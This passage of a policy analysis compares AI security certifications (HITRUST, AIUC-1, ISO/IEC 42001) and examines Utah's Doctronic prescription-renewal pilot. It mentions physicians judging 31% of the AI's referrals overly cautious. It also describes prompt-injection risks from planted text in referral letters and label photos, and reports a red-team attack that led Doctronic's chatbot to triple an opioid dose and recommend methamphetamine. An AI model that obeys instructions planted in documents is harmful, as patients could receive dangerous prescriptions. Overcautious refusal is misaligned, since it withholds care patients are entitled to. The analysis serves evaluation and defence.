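Other requirements cover input and output filters, limits on what the model may do, logs, and a way for humans to intervene.

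An outside firm accredited by HITRUST carries out the assessment. For the testing requirement, HITRUST suggests that the firm check a sample of the company's security reports to confirm that the tests took place on time and that the company dealt with the results. The company, not the assessor, arranges the attacks on the product. The requirement includes no minimum number of attacks and no maximum rate at which they may succeed.

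Suppose the maker of the example tool tests it with 50 hostile letters, finds that three produce a false summary, and adds a warning to the screen. An assessor could truthfully confirm that the company tested for AI threats and responded, even though clinics would still get false summaries from about 6% of such letters.

The choice of test also depends on what the company thinks prompt injection is. HITRUST defines it as an adversary crafting malicious "user prompts". Testers who took this definition literally might type hostile questions into the tool but never send it a referral letter, because a letter isn't a user prompt. HITRUST also treats the risk that an AI system harms individuals as separate from security, so a company could meet the requirements without measuring clinical harm.

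HITRUST's two-year certificate requires an average score of at least 62 in every subject area (HITRUST, 2024), so a company could in principle do badly on attack testing and make up for it on other requirements in the same area. For example, if an area had five requirements, four scores of 80 and one of zero would average 64.

The rules on suppliers are stricter. A company can rely at least partly on its AI supplier's own HITRUST assessment for 25 of the 44 requirements, but not for the three in the table, so the maker of the example tool would have to test its own product.

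The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the general assessment it accompanies. If the supplier replaces the foundation model during that time, the company must update its threat analysis and test again before deploying the new model. An assessor would normally see the reports at the next assessment. A change that the supplier doesn't announce would not trigger the update or the new tests.

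HITRUST earns money by selling credits for assessment reports, and assessors work for the companies they assess. HITRUST advertises that 99.4% of certified environments reported no breaches over two years, but it gives no comparison with similar uncertified companies. The figure also would not change if the attack in the anticoagulant letter succeeded, because a false summary exposes no data and the company would have no breach to report.

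### AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires third parties to test the product. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, describes more than 50 safeguards in six areas, with quarterly tests and annual certification. The audit firm Schellman lists adversarial testing and safeguards against prompt injection under security. Sensiba, another firm that sells AIUC-1 services, says the assessment covers the agents themselves as well as the policies around them.

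A clinic that processes 200 letters each working day handles about 13,000 in a quarter and 52,000 in a year, so a newly vulnerable tool could process four times as many letters between yearly tests as between quarterly ones. But a quarterly test might include thirty hostile letters or three thousand, so a hospital would need to ask how many were used. AIUC-1 is also meant for agents, so a scribe that only writes notes might not qualify.

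The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company publishes the AIUC-1 standard. The company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Underwriting means deciding which risks to insure and at what price. An insurer that covers the agents it certifies would lose money if its tests were too easy, which gives it an incentive to test strictly that ordinary auditors lack. But it also needs customers, who may not keep paying for a test they fail. Mindgard and the standards body BSI have a stake too. Mindgard sells adversarial testing, and BSI sells the certification, which its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes as adversarial testing combined with a structured audit.

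ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks that the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and followed its own procedures. As with ISO/IEC 27001, certification applies to the organisation, not its product. According to Mindgard's comparison, AIUC-1 includes adversarial testing and ISO/IEC 42001 does not. ISO sells the standard, and separate certification bodies sell the audits.

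| | HITRUST AI security | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A deployed AI system and its security controls | An AI agent and the controls around it | The company's management of AI |
| Who attacks the product | The company or testers it hires | Outside testers | Nobody, unless the company's own procedures call for it |
| How often | Yearly, and before a new model | Quarterly | No fixed interval |
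| Length of certificate | One or two years | One year | Usually three years, with yearly audits |
| After a model change | The company tests again before deployment | Outsiders test again by the next quarter | The company follows its own procedure |
| What a hospital may believe about planted instructions | The company has considered them and done some security testing | An outsider has recently attacked the agent | The company has a process that should consider them |

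None of these certificates includes the attack success rate for referral letters. The test reports behind a HITRUST or AIUC-1 certificate might, so a hospital should ask for them and check which model version the testers used, how outside text reached it and how many attacks they tried.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic, a New York start-up, offers an AI system that renews prescriptions. Its Utah pilot operates under SB 149, the law that created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive state rules temporarily so that companies can test AI under supervision. Despite its title, the Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is a signed contract from October 2025. In it, the state's licensing division agrees not to take action against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, such as practising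 without a licence, when its AI renews prescriptions within the agreed terms.

The contract runs for twelve months and can be extended once, by up to twelve more. It expressly does not endorse or approve Doctronic's technology, and it leaves federal law and patients' legal remedies in place, so the FDA could still intervene. In January 2026 the agency declined to comment and called the matter outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to step in, as the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported. A system intended to authorise renewals by itself has thus had less federal scrutiny than UpDoc, which adjusts insulin within a clinician's plan.

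The patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the label on her medicine. The software reads the photograph, matches the name, and checks the prescription against Surescripts, an outside source of prescription records. The AI then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The 192 drugs it may renew include two anticoagulants, apixaban and rivaroxaban.

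If ordinary code enforces these limits, an attacker who took over the whole conversation could get at most another renewal of a drug that somebody had already prescribed. Planted text in the photograph could misstate the dose, but the patient can't easily alter the outside record that the software checks it against. The medical questions have less protection. If planted text led the AI to record that a patient on apixaban had no bleeding when she did, the renewal would be within every limit and still be dangerous. A patient who wanted the drug could also lie to the AI or to a human doctor.

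The contract requires physicians to check renewals in three stages. They review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy for the next 1,000, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review describes the first stage as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, a much larger number. The measures include agreement with physicians, successful transmission to pharmacies, requests for human review and patient satisfaction, all of which come from ordinary use. The contract's cybersecurity clause mainly concerns data leaks and doesn't require testing with hostile input.

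### Results so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

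So in every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed about six prescriptions that a physician wanted to look into further. The contract's measures for Doctronic have no numerical pass mark. Utah's later agreement with another company, Legion, requires more than 98% physician agreement on the first 250 decisions and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would miss both marks, although the two companies' cases may differ.

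The 91% is also limited as evidence about injection, because the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, much as the clinician using the example tool relies on its summary. If something in the conversation had distorted the AI's account of the patient's symptoms, the physician would have seen that distorted account and might well have agreed with the renewal.

In March 2026, Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported that Mindgard had attacked a related product, Doctronic's public chatbot, and made it triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and spread false claims about vaccines. Mindgard said that it told Doctronic in January and that the flaws persisted after Doctronic's support system marked the issue as resolved. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied that the company tests its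 systems against attacks, and that Utah's programme has strict eligibility rules and excludes controlled substances whatever appears in a conversation.

Pavelle's reply answers the OxyContin result well, because a fixed exclusion doesn't depend on the model. It is weaker on the false medical statements. Axios notes that a malicious user could influence medical summaries within a session, and a physician may rely on those summaries when reviewing a renewal. However, Mindgard tested the public chatbot, so its results don't show how often an attack on the renewal system would succeed.

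In a status report about three months after launch, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than minor to moderate risks. The Office acknowledged an outside report of vulnerabilities but concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". That conclusion is reasonable for honest patients but doesn't cover attackers, who were the subject of the outside report.

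On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That was a sound reason to continue the first stage, but it would not justify moving to the later stages, when drugs can reach patients before any physician has looked at the case.

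The state has since tightened the pilot. Slides from the State of Utah list outside validation of the reported data, clearer liability terms, stronger health record requirements and the removal of one drug. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it remains unclear whether the company would be responsible for mistakes as a doctor would. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Mello has also warned, according to TechTarget, that vendors may significantly change a tool after it is accepted, with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, already provides for regular updates and for training on clinical outcomes, so the version that later works without physicians may differ from the one they checked.

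By October the programme covered four companies, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). A participating hospital can learn from the Doctronic pilot that physicians have usually agreed with the AI on ordinary requests and that the state can cancel the agreement at any time.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office also considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider. With the record, the AI could notice a bleeding episode that the patient forgot to mention. But it would also read letters and notes from outside clinics, which could contain hidden instructions. Comparing its decisions with those of physicians on ordinary requests would not show whether it follows such instructions.
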